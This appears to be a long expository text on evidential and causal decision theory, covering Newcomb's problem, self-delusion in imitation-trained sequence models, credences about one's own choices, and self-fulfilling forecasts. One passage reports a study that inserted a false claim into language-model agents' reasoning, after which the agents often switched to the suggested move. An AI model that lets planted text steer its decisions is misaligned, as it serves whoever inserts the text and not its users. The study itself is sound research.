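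Past decisions can also make an outcome look inevitable. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) describes Swiss records in which unemployed people at high risk of staying out of work had been less likely to get the most effective job training programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them. Some people want to reserve the best programmes for those at moderate risk, on the grounds that high-risk people won't benefit, while others want to put those at highest risk first. Zezulka and Genin estimated that putting the highest-risk people first would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising average long-term unemployment. They couldn't have learned this from forecasts of who would stay unemployed under the existing policy.

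None of this refutes evidential decision theory. The earlier doctors' decisions to treat were evidence of severe illness because those doctors had seen the patients. If a doctor can't see how ill a patient is, her own decision to treat isn't evidence of severity, so her P(death | treatment) should be 22.5%, regardless of the death rate among treated patients in the raw record.

### Newcomb's problem

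The two theories disagree when the agent's choice is evidence of something it can't affect. The best-known example is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

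Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential values are

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

For the causal comparison, let p be the probability that the million is in the box. The predictor has already acted, so the choice can't change p. Taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for any value of p.

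Savage's formula can favor taking one box or both, depending on how one defines the states. If the states are "the million is there" and "the box is empty", taking both boxes dominates. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Evidential theorists require states to be probabilistically independent of the act, which allows the second pair. Causal theorists require causal independence, which allows the first pair but not the second, because once the contents are fixed, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was right.

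The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. One box therefore seems the obvious choice for someone who only wants money. Causal theorists reply that the people who took one box were lucky in what they were offered, and that each could have had $1,001,000 by taking both, since the million was already there. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares these people to business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers but didn't get rich by flying business class.

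The same textbook gives a strong argument for taking both boxes. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted you to get as much money as possible would advise you to take both, whether the box held the million or was empty. Since you already know her advice, you might as well follow it without asking.

An evidential theorist can reply that the friend's advice suits someone who knows what is in the box. Everitt and colleagues point out that their evidential agents also take both boxes once they have looked inside. An agent that hasn't looked has to go by the odds, which strongly favour taking one box. But this reply has the awkward implication that an evidential agent should pay to avoid finding out. In the textbook's version, the predictor is 95% accurate and threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent pays £100,000. If the agent pays and takes one box, it expects £850,000.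 If it refuses, it will learn the contents and take both boxes, so it expects only £51,000.

Philosophers haven't settled the matter. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Some causal theorists accept that a rational person should become disposed to take one box before the prediction, since the disposition affects what the predictor does. They still think taking one box afterwards is irrational.

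The two sides can agree on the policy forecast. A causal theorist who is about to take both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty, and her average winnings will be $11,000. She denies only that the $990,000 figure gives her a reason to take one box.

### When the agent can see what the act is a sign of

Evidential decision theory does worse in another kind of case. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes somebody who believes this, and who values smoking at 1 and avoiding cancer at 10. This person thinks the chance of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers.

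Smoking then has an evidential value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not smoking has 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. By this formula, the person should not smoke. But given this person's beliefs, giving up smoking wouldn't lower the chance of cancer. It would only remove a sign of the gene, and the person would lose some enjoyment.

Evidential theorists answer this with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, the person can notice that desire. Once they have, lighting a cigarette gives them no further evidence about the gene. The chance of cancer is then the same whether or not they smoke, so smoking is the better choice under the evidential formula too. Similarly, a doctor who has examined a patient learns nothing more about how ill the patient is from her own choice of treatment.

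The defence works when the agent can observe whatever links its act to the hidden state. Critics such as Lewis object that some agents don't know their own desires and beliefs. The philosopher Paul Horwich adds that a person may know both without knowing how they produce a choice. In Newcomb's problem, the defence can fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

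### A whole policy as evidence

Everitt and colleagues extend these theories to agents that make a series of choices. Their agent is part of the world it models, and hidden features of the world may influence what it does. Its model also covers its own future actions, and must give each one a nonzero probability so that P(Y | A) is always defined.

Before each step, the agent has a history of past actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for it to forecast the next observation:

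Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action)

Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action and all later actions under the policy)

Causal: P(next observation | history, do(next action))

They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent may meet a kitten, and stroking it is pleasant but is also a sign of having the parasite. Before meeting the kitten, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it.

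In their example, the agent loses 10 if it has the parasite and goes untreated, and 4 if it sees the doctor. If it thinks it has an even chance of being infected, skipping the doctor has an expected loss of about 5, so it should see the doctor, and the action-evidential agent does. The policy-evidential agent first considers that it wouldn't stroke a kitten if it met one. It treats this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor if its estimated chance of infection falls far enough below 40%. But it may never meet a kitten, and its health was fixed before it made any plans.

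The causal theory has no such split. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same forecast for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone, because the agent learns nothing from its own future interventions.

They also tried the theories on two longer versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

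| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with contract | Doesn't sign; one box | Doesn't sign; one box | Signs; one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Doesn't look; one box | Doesn't look; one box | Doesn't mind looking; both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't stroke | Doesn't stroke | Strokes |
| Kitten with doctor | Pays doctor; doesn't stroke | No doctor; doesn't stroke | Pays doctor; strokes |

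Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility an agent following it gets. They accept neither theory as final because, by that standard, the causal agent loses in Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents lose in the kitten problem. Causal theorists would reject the standard because it credits an agent's choice for the better offer the agent was given.

The causal agent has another weakness that doesn't depend on this dispute. Its choice can change if a modeller describes the same uncertainty as chance in the environment instead of as a hidden state, even though the probabilities of all actions and observations stay the same. The evidential agents' choices don't change. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding which description to use.

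### Models that learn from their own outputs

Besides weighing an act it might take, the agent has to decide what to infer from its past acts. This matters for sequence models, which learn from recorded data to predict what comes next, as a language model does with text. A sequence model trained on records of an expert at work can also imitate the expert by carrying out the actions it predicts.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such imitation can go wrong. One box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that watches the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

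Now the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its pick as though the expert had made it, it assigns a 100% chance to the prize being in that box, when the true chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

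Their remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken the action, so the model learns about θ from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

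Ortega and colleagues tried both methods on a gambling task with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model updated on its own actions as if they were the expert's, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs. In one of those two runs, it chose the same lever in 19 of 20 rounds, although that lever paid only five times. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it found the best lever in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often each method fails, but the formulas explain the difference.

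Suppose the model picks arm 3 and gets nothing. A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is a bad arm as if it is the best one, so it should count against arm 3. But the expert would be six times as likely to pick arm 3 if it were the best arm as if another arm were. A model that treats its own pick as the expert's therefore multiplies the odds of arm 3 being best, relative to each other arm, by 6 × 1/3 = 2, and so becomes more confident in arm 3 after a failure.

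The same thing can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu has tacos, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. The assistant predicts its next statement from text that includes its earlier ones. If it treats its first statement as something a knowledgeable person wrote, it mistakes its own invention for evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu.

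A similar error affects planners that start from a desired result and predict what the expert did when that result occurred. For example, a model could assume that it will find the prize and then predict the expert's action. But the model chose this assumption, so the assumption is not evidence of where the prize is.

Treating actions as interventions requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to be there, the model would be right to become certain, after choosing a box, that it held the prize. The recorded choices and results could be the same whether or not opening a box had this effect, so the model may not be able to determine from the data alone which formula to use.

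Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids the delusion. The model predicts the expert's next action and then acts. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done, and the trainer scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The method needs an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. Recordings aren't enough, because they don't show what would happen after the model departs from what the expert did. Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem.

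*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relates this to "causal confusion", a failure in systems that learn to drive by imitation. When a human driver brakes for a hazard, a brake light on the dashboard comes on. A system that sees the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on. The hazard plays the role of θ, a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

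*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how text inside an agent's reasoning affects its choices. The researchers interrupted agents that were reasoning about moves on a grid and inserted a sentence claiming that another look at the grid showed the agent's second choice to be correct. The main analysis covered 201 cases in which the agent eventually made a different move without interference.

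The agent always switched to the suggested move when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. It still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 95% or more. Comparison with a neutral sentence indicated that the content of the suggestion mattered more than the interruption. The result fits the worry about self-delusion but doesn't test it directly, because the researchers wrote the sentence suggesting the move. The agent may have relied on that sentence as it would on a check it had really made.

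But an agent should sometimes treat its past actions as evidence. In Everitt and colleagues' model, even the causal agent does this, because the hidden state may have influenced those actions. If a parasite makes the agent stroke kittens, having stroked one is evidence that the agent has the parasite. In the prize example, by contrast, the model picked a box at random, so the prize's location couldn't have influenced the pick. An agent should therefore ask whether anything it doesn't now know influenced its past actions. If a hospital's system chose treatments using test results that it later deleted, its past choices are still evidence of those results.

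### When the two probabilities agree

P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)) are equal if the agent's act reveals nothing about the hidden state, so that P(s | A) = P(s). This is true if the agent has already observed everything that links its act to the outcome, as in the prize example when the model knows where the prize is. It is also true if the agent chooses with a random device that nobody could predict and that has no other link to the outcome.

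The choice may be the same even when the probabilities differ. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential formula favours taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. With a less accurate predictor, both theories recommend taking both boxes.

The threshold can be much higher. In the textbook's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so causal theory recommends it. If each is 80% confident that the other will choose the same way, evidential theory recommends silence, with an expected sentence of 2.4 years instead of 4. Below two-thirds confidence, evidential theory also recommends confessing.

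Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle which theory is right. The theories usually recommend the same action in such decisions, so a doctor or a central bank can ignore the dispute and concentrate on estimating effects correctly. The dispute matters most when someone has predicted the agent's choice or when another agent reasons similarly. In some of these cases, such as the Death in Damascus puzzle, the causal values shift as the agent becomes surer of what it will do.

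Everitt and colleagues think such situations are fairly common, since employers try to predict whether staff will be honest and parents try to predict what their children will do. If the stakes are high enough, the theories give different answers even when these predictions are only slightly better than chance. Predictions about an AI system may be much more accurate, because the predictor may have access to its source code.

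## Assigning probabilities to one's own choice

A policy forecast needs a probability for each action the agent might take. Suppose the intensive-care staff are meeting to decide whether to give the patients in Hudson's example extra care, which would cut their risk of death from 90% to 20%. Before the meeting ends, a hospital manager asks what share of these patients will die next month. If the staff think they are 80% likely to approve the extra care, their answer is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%.

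Several philosophers would object to the 80%. They hold that an agent who is deciding what to do cannot, or should not, assign probabilities to the options. Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of this view, summarized it as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The view applies only to the choice the agent is making now. Levi allows agents to predict their later choices, and onlookers can predict the current one.

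### Weak and strong versions

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that it does not give them any probabilities at all. The staff's 80% is compatible only with the weak thesis.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that the weak thesis is false as Rabinowicz states it. An agent can be certain that it will choose one of its options, and it then assigns a probability of 1 to a prediction about its choice. Levi calls this a quibble. His more substantial point is that something with a probability of 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is logically possible that it won't.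 An option could likewise have a probability of 0 and remain open. Levi therefore requires only that the agent regard every option as a "serious possibility", meaning that nothing the agent fully believes rules it out. The change matters mainly when there are infinitely many options.

The strong thesis matters more for forecasting because it covers everything the choice affects. If E is an event that depends on whether the agent does A, then

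P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

For the staff, this is (34% − 90%) / (20% − 90%) = 80%. Anyone who accepts the two action-conditional forecasts and reports 34% has therefore assigned an act credence, even if they don't mention it. If the strong thesis is right, the staff can't give the manager a single figure until they have decided.

An agent can still make action-conditional forecasts if the thesis is true. The usual definition of P(E | A) divides by P(A), but Frank Ramsey, who gave the first systematic account of probability as degree of belief in the 1920s, thought that one could have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. Rabinowicz takes a similar view and requires only that the missing probabilities could be filled in consistently. Interventional probabilities avoid the problem, since P(E | do(A)) doesn't depend on how likely the agent is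 to do A.

Levi thinks the thesis still undermines Newcomb's problem. He reads the puzzle as stating how often people take one box when the predictor expects them to. An evidential theorist needs to know the reverse, how likely it is that the predictor expected one box if the agent takes one. Calculating this requires assuming a probability for each prediction, which, combined with the stated frequencies, fixes the agent's act credences. For example, if the predictor expects one box half the time and each prediction comes true 99% of the time, the agent's chance of taking one box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%. Levi concludes that the puzzle isn't a proper decision problem. However, a version that states how accurate the predictor is for each choice, as in the calculation of $990,000 and $11,000 above, doesn't need the assumed probabilities.

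### Betting on one's own choice

Ramsey measured degrees of belief by bets. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, their probability of rain is 90/200 = 45%. This ratio of price to payout is called the betting rate. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that the method fails when people bet on their own choices.

Suppose a woman can go to a concert, which is worth 10 to her, or to a film, which is worth 9. Someone offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if she goes to the film. Her possible results are:

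| | Concert | Film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 9 |
| Accept the bet | 9 | 13 |

An onlooker should accept this bet only if the chance that she goes to the film is at least 20%. The woman herself should accept it even if she had been almost certain she would go to the concert, because she can then go to the film and end up with 13.

Changing the stakes shows that the odds are irrelevant to her. A bet that costs 0.2 and pays 1 has the same betting rate of 20%, but it raises the value of the film only to 9.8, so she should refuse it and go to the concert. A bet that costs 96 and pays 100 would attract an onlooker only if they were at least 96% sure of the film, but she should accept it because it raises the film's value to 13. Her decision depends on whether her net gain exceeds 1, the difference in value between the concert and the film, so her bets reveal her utilities and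 not a probability.

Rabinowicz objects that this argument assumes the woman will go to the film once she accepts the bet. If she might go to the concert anyway, she risks ending up with 9, or far less if the bet costs 96. She can be sure of choosing the film only if she is sure that she will act rationally. But if she is sure of that and no one offers her a bet, she must give the film a probability of 0, which the weak thesis rules out. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would then depend on denying the weak one.

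The argument doesn't require this certainty. Even if the woman thinks only that she will probably go to the film if she accepts the bet, the offer makes her more likely to go, so it changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this version but concludes that betting rates can't measure act credences, not that there are no act credences. Similarly, a cold thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of water, but the water had a temperature before anyone measured it.

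He also describes an arrangement that wouldn't disturb the choice. The woman agrees to buy or sell a bet on the film at a fixed price, without knowing which she will have to do. She has no idea how likely either is, so the agreement gives her no reason to favour the film or the concert. Suppose the bet pays 5 if she chooses the film, and she thinks she is 30% likely to do so. The bet is then worth 1.5 to her. If the price is 1, she expects to gain 0.5 by buying and lose 0.5 by selling. To avoid an expected loss in either case, she can accept only a price of 1.5, and dividing that by the payout of 5 gives her probability of 30%.

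Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare and that the result depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under Levi's own rule, she should refuse the agreement. The example still shows that an act credence can have a coherent connection to betting, even if nobody could use it to measure real people's credences.

### Levi's argument

Levi reaches the strong thesis by a different route. Suppose the woman can buy a bet that pays 5 if she goes to the concert, which she already prefers. She now has four options, since she can accept or refuse the bet and go to either event. If the bet's price is C, going to the concert gives her 15 − C with the bet and 10 without it. She should therefore be willing to pay any price up to 5, which makes her betting rate for the concert 5/5 = 1.

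If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will go to the concert. The weak thesis then implies that the film is no longer one of her options. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its options.

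Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together is different from being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but would not want to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, if the woman pays 5 for the bet and has a 5% chance of going to the film, she breaks even 95% of the time and loses 5 otherwise. Her expected loss is 0.25, so she should refuse the bet.

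Levi answers that such doubts cannot arise in his example, because accepting the bet and going to the concert is a single option, and an agent must be confident of carrying out any option it chooses. If the woman has to consider the bet separately because she doesn't know where she will go, she isn't deciding where to go.

Levi's answer is reasonable for somebody who makes both choices at once, but it weakens the link between bets and beliefs. The woman would pay 5 because she controls whether she wins. Levi himself says that her betting rate here doesn't reveal how strongly she believes she will go to the concert. He also says his argument always depended on treating betting rates as probabilities, and that people who assign act credences aren't necessarily incoherent. He claims that such credences can't be used to calculate expected values in the decision, which makes them a "useless epiphenomenon".

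### Whether act credences are useful

Spohn had also argued that act credences are useless for choosing. The intensive-care example supports this, because the expected utilities of extra care (70) and ordinary care (10) don't include the probability that the unit will choose either option. The staff should choose extra care whether they started out 80% or 8% likely to do so.

Rabinowicz questions whether this is a reason to give up act credences. The staff may have based their 80% on good evidence, such as their previous decisions, and starting the meeting doesn't discredit that evidence. Act credences may also help them decide what to think about, since they can reasonably spend less time on an option that looks poor and that they are very unlikely to choose. And in cases like Death in Damascus, act credences help explain why an agent keeps changing its mind. Spohn replied to Rabinowicz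 that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, and that decision theory isn't one.

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, agrees that act credences play no part in justifying a choice but thinks they are needed to explain how the agent reaches it. On Joyce's account, as described in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), an agent who sees an act as under its control believes that deciding on the act will bring it about. During deliberation, the agent's confidence that it will decide on the act rises or falls with how good the act looks. It has made its decision when that confidence reaches certainty.

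Becoming more confident that one will choose something because one wants to choose it sounds like wishful thinking. A patient who becomes more confident of recovering because she wants to recover has gained no evidence that she will. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling under the right conditions. If a woman's certainty that she will choose a concert makes her choose it, her certainty is correct and she has evidence for it. Joyce adds that a deliberating agent can therefore ignore earlier evidence about what it is likely to do, a claim he calls the "evidential autonomy thesis".

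Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, also connects an agent's credences about its own acts with control. On his account, an agent sees itself as controlling a set of options if its probabilities for them track how desirable it finds them. He offers this as a middle course for an agent whose model of the world includes itself.

*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) rejects the crowding-out thesis outright and suggests many theoretical roles for credences about one's options. Hájek also objects to the gaps that the thesis leaves in an agent's beliefs. In one of his examples, quoted in *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), you think in the afternoon that you are 50% likely to choose red wine with dinner. When you start deliberating at seven o'clock, the thesis requires that probability to disappear, although you have learned nothing about wine or yourself. After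 you decide, a probability appears again. Standard Bayesian theory says that probabilities should change only in response to evidence.

In another of Hájek's examples, you study an unnamed person's situation and estimate how likely they are to choose each option, then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if this discovery left you with no estimates, especially since people usually have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do.

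### What "credence" and "deliberation" mean

Liu and Price think it is ordinary for an agent to lack a settled probability for a while. In their example, a detective named Marple is 75% sure before lunch that the butler is guilty. At lunch she finds new evidence and spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time it would be misleading to report that she is still 75% sure, but she hasn't arrived at a new figure. They regard deliberation as another kind of updating that takes time.

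The comparison is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence and the dinner guest doesn't. Liu and Price therefore add a second explanation, from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering whether it is raining, not by studying your own mind. Moran calls this "transparency" and thinks it applies to action too. If the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest "Will you have toast today?", the guest answers by deciding whether to have toast. If the owner then asks "And do you expect to order toast today?", the guest can only treat it as the same question. "Do you expect to order toast tomorrow?" is different, because it is a request for a prediction.

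Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. Ramsey and Levi use "credence" for a state that responds to evidence. On that usage, the woman's growing inclination towards the concert is an intention, and she acquires a credence only once she has formed that intention. Joyce counts the inclination itself as a special kind of belief. Both sides agree that the inclination exists, that it can vary in strength and that earlier evidence doesn't have to determine it. Joyce describes act probabilities as "a kind of epiphenomena", which is very close to Levi's phrase.

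"Deliberation" is also ambiguous. It can mean the whole process, which may last weeks, or just the moments in which an agent revises its inclination. An agent can pause partway through the process and estimate what it will probably do, even if it can't do so while revising.

The word "agent" raises a similar problem. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone predicts his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If the man and his phone together count as one agent, that agent has act credences throughout. Liu and Price think that on a more familiar notion of agency, the phone isn't part of the agent because it doesn't share responsibility for what the man decides.

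This diagnosis works well for Joyce and Levi, but it doesn't remove every disagreement. Liu and Price still deny that an agent, in their sense, can hold an evidence-based credence about an action while deliberating about it. Someone who keeps such a credence throughout deliberation would be a counterexample to their claim.

### Certainty about an open choice

In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that such people exist. She distinguishes the question of whether you will lose a match from the question of whether to lose it. Evidence about your opponent's skill helps answer the first question, while answering the second requires reasons for or against losing. Evidence that you will lose, however strong, is not a decision to lose, but it can affect that decision. For example, you might throw the match to save your strength because you expect to lose anyway.

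Hieronymi then distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are "impervious" to one's decisions. Suppose a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness, and nothing the patient does will change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in deciding whether to become ill. By contrast, someone may be certain of accepting a job because they are certain they will decide to accept it. That outcome still depends on the decision, so it would be unreasonable not to decide.

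An opponent could say that this person is certain only because they have already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case where the certainty comes from someone else. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and a close friend who knows how she thinks is confident that she will. The woman trusts her friend completely, so she believes that she will adopt and may even begin to plan for it. But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, her trust in the prediction can only grow.

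If the case is possible, it counts against the strong thesis, because the woman has an act credence based on evidence and keeps it while she makes up her mind. Liu and Price could reply that she sets the prediction aside whenever she weighs the reasons. She may stop thinking about it then, but people keep many beliefs they aren't thinking about. If her sister phoned during those weeks to ask whether to expect a niece or nephew, the woman could say "almost certainly" without having decided and without restarting her deliberation.

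The case is less decisive against Levi's version of the weak thesis. If the woman is certain enough to rule out not adopting, Levi would say that she no longer has a choice to make. Hieronymi would answer that she does, because the adoption depends on her decision. But absolute certainty causes a practical difficulty, because she may need to revise her friend's prediction. The prediction is about how she will judge the reasons once she has thought about them, so if she finds a serious reason against adopting that her friend didn't know about, she should become less confident in it. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't lower a probability of 1, as it could a probability of 0.99. A forecaster who is still deciding therefore has good reason to stop short of 1, and loses almost nothing by doing so.

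The prediction may also depend on her thinking the decision through. The friend expects her to adopt because she will find the reasons convincing. If she stops considering them because her friend has told her the answer, the friend's grounds for the prediction no longer apply. She might still adopt, but only because the prediction was self-fulfilling.

Hieronymi's other example makes it harder to say that the agent has secretly decided. A woman pays neuroscientists to make sure that at 7:30 every morning she decides to go for a walk. At seven she sees the rain and decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she decides to walk. At seven she had predicted that she would walk and decided that she wouldn't, so her prediction can't have been her decision.

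### Act credences in a policy forecast

The staff need act credences only for actions that would lead to different outcomes. If they were choosing between two drugs that both left the risk at 20%, they could forecast 20% without any idea which drug they would pick. When the outcomes differ, the staff can avoid assigning act credences by giving the manager a forecast conditional on each action instead of a single figure. Even a supporter of the strong thesis can accept that answer, but it is of limited use to a manager who has to plan staffing today.

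The staff should also separate the chance that they approve the extra care from the chance that patients get it once it is approved. Rabinowicz notes that supporters of the thesis hold that only the choice itself is unpredictable, not its implementation. If staff shortages mean that 5% of patients will miss the extra care after it is approved, the forecast after approval is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%. The staff get the 5% from staffing records, as they might for any other forecast.

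The safest times to form an act credence are before deliberation starts and after it ends. Before, the staff can use their record of similar decisions, as an onlooker would. After, the decision is the best evidence, and they should replace the 34% with 23.5%. If the manager needs a figure during the meeting, the staff can give a provisional one and note the time, or ask a colleague outside the meeting to estimate it.

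The staff should not let any of these figures settle their decision. Suppose the unit has approved only one in ten such proposals in the past. A forecast based on that record, ignoring staff shortages, would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 90% = 83%. The staff would be wrong to conclude from the 83% that most of these patients will die whatever they do. The figure is high because they usually refuse, and they are free to approve. Joyce thinks it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it.

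An earlier prediction sometimes does give someone a reason to act. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, who enjoys doing the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. Liu and Price mention a person who wants to prove an earlier prediction right. If another ward has already lent nurses because it expected the staff to approve the extra care, refusing may now waste the nurses' time. In each case, whoever is deciding should count the effect as part of the value of the outcome. The nurses' wasted time would make refusing less valuable, but the 80% chance of approval would still add nothing to the value of approving.

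## Making the forecast and the decision agree

The staff at the meeting could tell the manager 34% without affecting their own decision. But under the unit's old rule, patients get extra care only when their forecast risk of death is over 70%, so the forecast decides the care. The unit therefore needs a forecast that is still right after staff have acted on it.

In Pearl's notation, with do(F) for issuing the forecast F, the condition for self-consistency is

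F = P(Y | do(F))

For a yes-or-no outcome, F is a single probability p. Let f(p) be the actual probability of the outcome once someone has issued p. A self-consistent forecast is a fixed point of f, meaning a value for which f(p) = p. f can have one fixed point, several or none, depending on how people respond to forecasts.

### Continuous responses

In the 1920s the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that forecasting the economy was hopeless, because forecasts of social events, unlike those of natural events, change what they describe. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes two 1954 papers that tried to answer him. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices. Herbert Simon considered elections, where a forecast can win votes for the leader (a bandwagon effect) or for the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Both papers concluded that a correct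 public forecast exists if the response to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose a candidate would get 59% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a point for every point above 50% that a forecast gives her. If a pollster publishes 59%, she gets 54.5%, and if the pollster publishes 54.5%, she gets 56.75%. But if the pollster publishes 56%, she loses three points and gets exactly 56%.

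Continuity is enough to guarantee that some forecast matches the share it produces. If the forecast is 0%, her actual share can't be lower than the forecast, and if it is 100%, her share can't be higher. A graph of her share against the forecast therefore starts on or above the line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so a continuous curve must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts with any finite number of outcomes.

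The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the correct forecast. To calculate 56%, the pollster had to know the strength of the underdog effect. Repeated correction would also work here, since each error is half the size of the one before. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition. There is exactly one fixed point if changing the forecast always moves the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

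Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some, such as Henshel, think real social responses are so rarely continuous that the 1954 results almost never apply. This seems too strong for large groups. Although each voter switches abruptly, a million voters switch at different points, so the total changes smoothly enough that rounding to whole votes hardly matters. The criticism is more convincing for a single institution with a cut-off. Large groups don't guarantee a correct prediction, however. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found, in a model of trade under uncertainty, that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

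### When no forecast is correct

The intensive-care unit has a cut-off at a forecast of 70%. When the forecast passes that level, the actual risk drops from 90% to 20%, so no forecast equals the risk that results from it.

| Reported risk | Care the unit gives | Actual risk | Mismatch | Expected Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Ordinary | 90% | 70 points | 0.58 |
| 70% | Ordinary | 90% | 20 points | 0.13 |
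| 71% | Extra | 20% | 51 points | 0.42 |
| 90% | Extra | 20% | 70 points | 0.65 |

The jump is why retraining never settles in Hudson's example, and why the best-scoring report is exactly 70%.

The unit can make a correct forecast possible by changing what it does at the cut-off. Suppose it responds to a forecast of exactly 70% by giving extra care to two patients in seven, chosen at random. The risk is then 2/7 × 20% + 5/7 × 90% = 70%, so the forecast is correct, and it is the only forecast that is.

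A less contrived change has much the same effect. Suppose the unit's doctors have different cut-offs, spread evenly between 60% and 80%, and the forecaster doesn't know who will be on duty. The chance of extra care rises gradually from 0 to 1 over that range, so the response is continuous. The correct forecast is about 67%, at which a third of the doctors would give extra care. But retraining still wouldn't find it, because in this range the risk falls by 3.5 points for every point added to the forecast. A model that started at 65% would go to 72.5%, then to about 46%, and then alternate between 90% and 20% forever.

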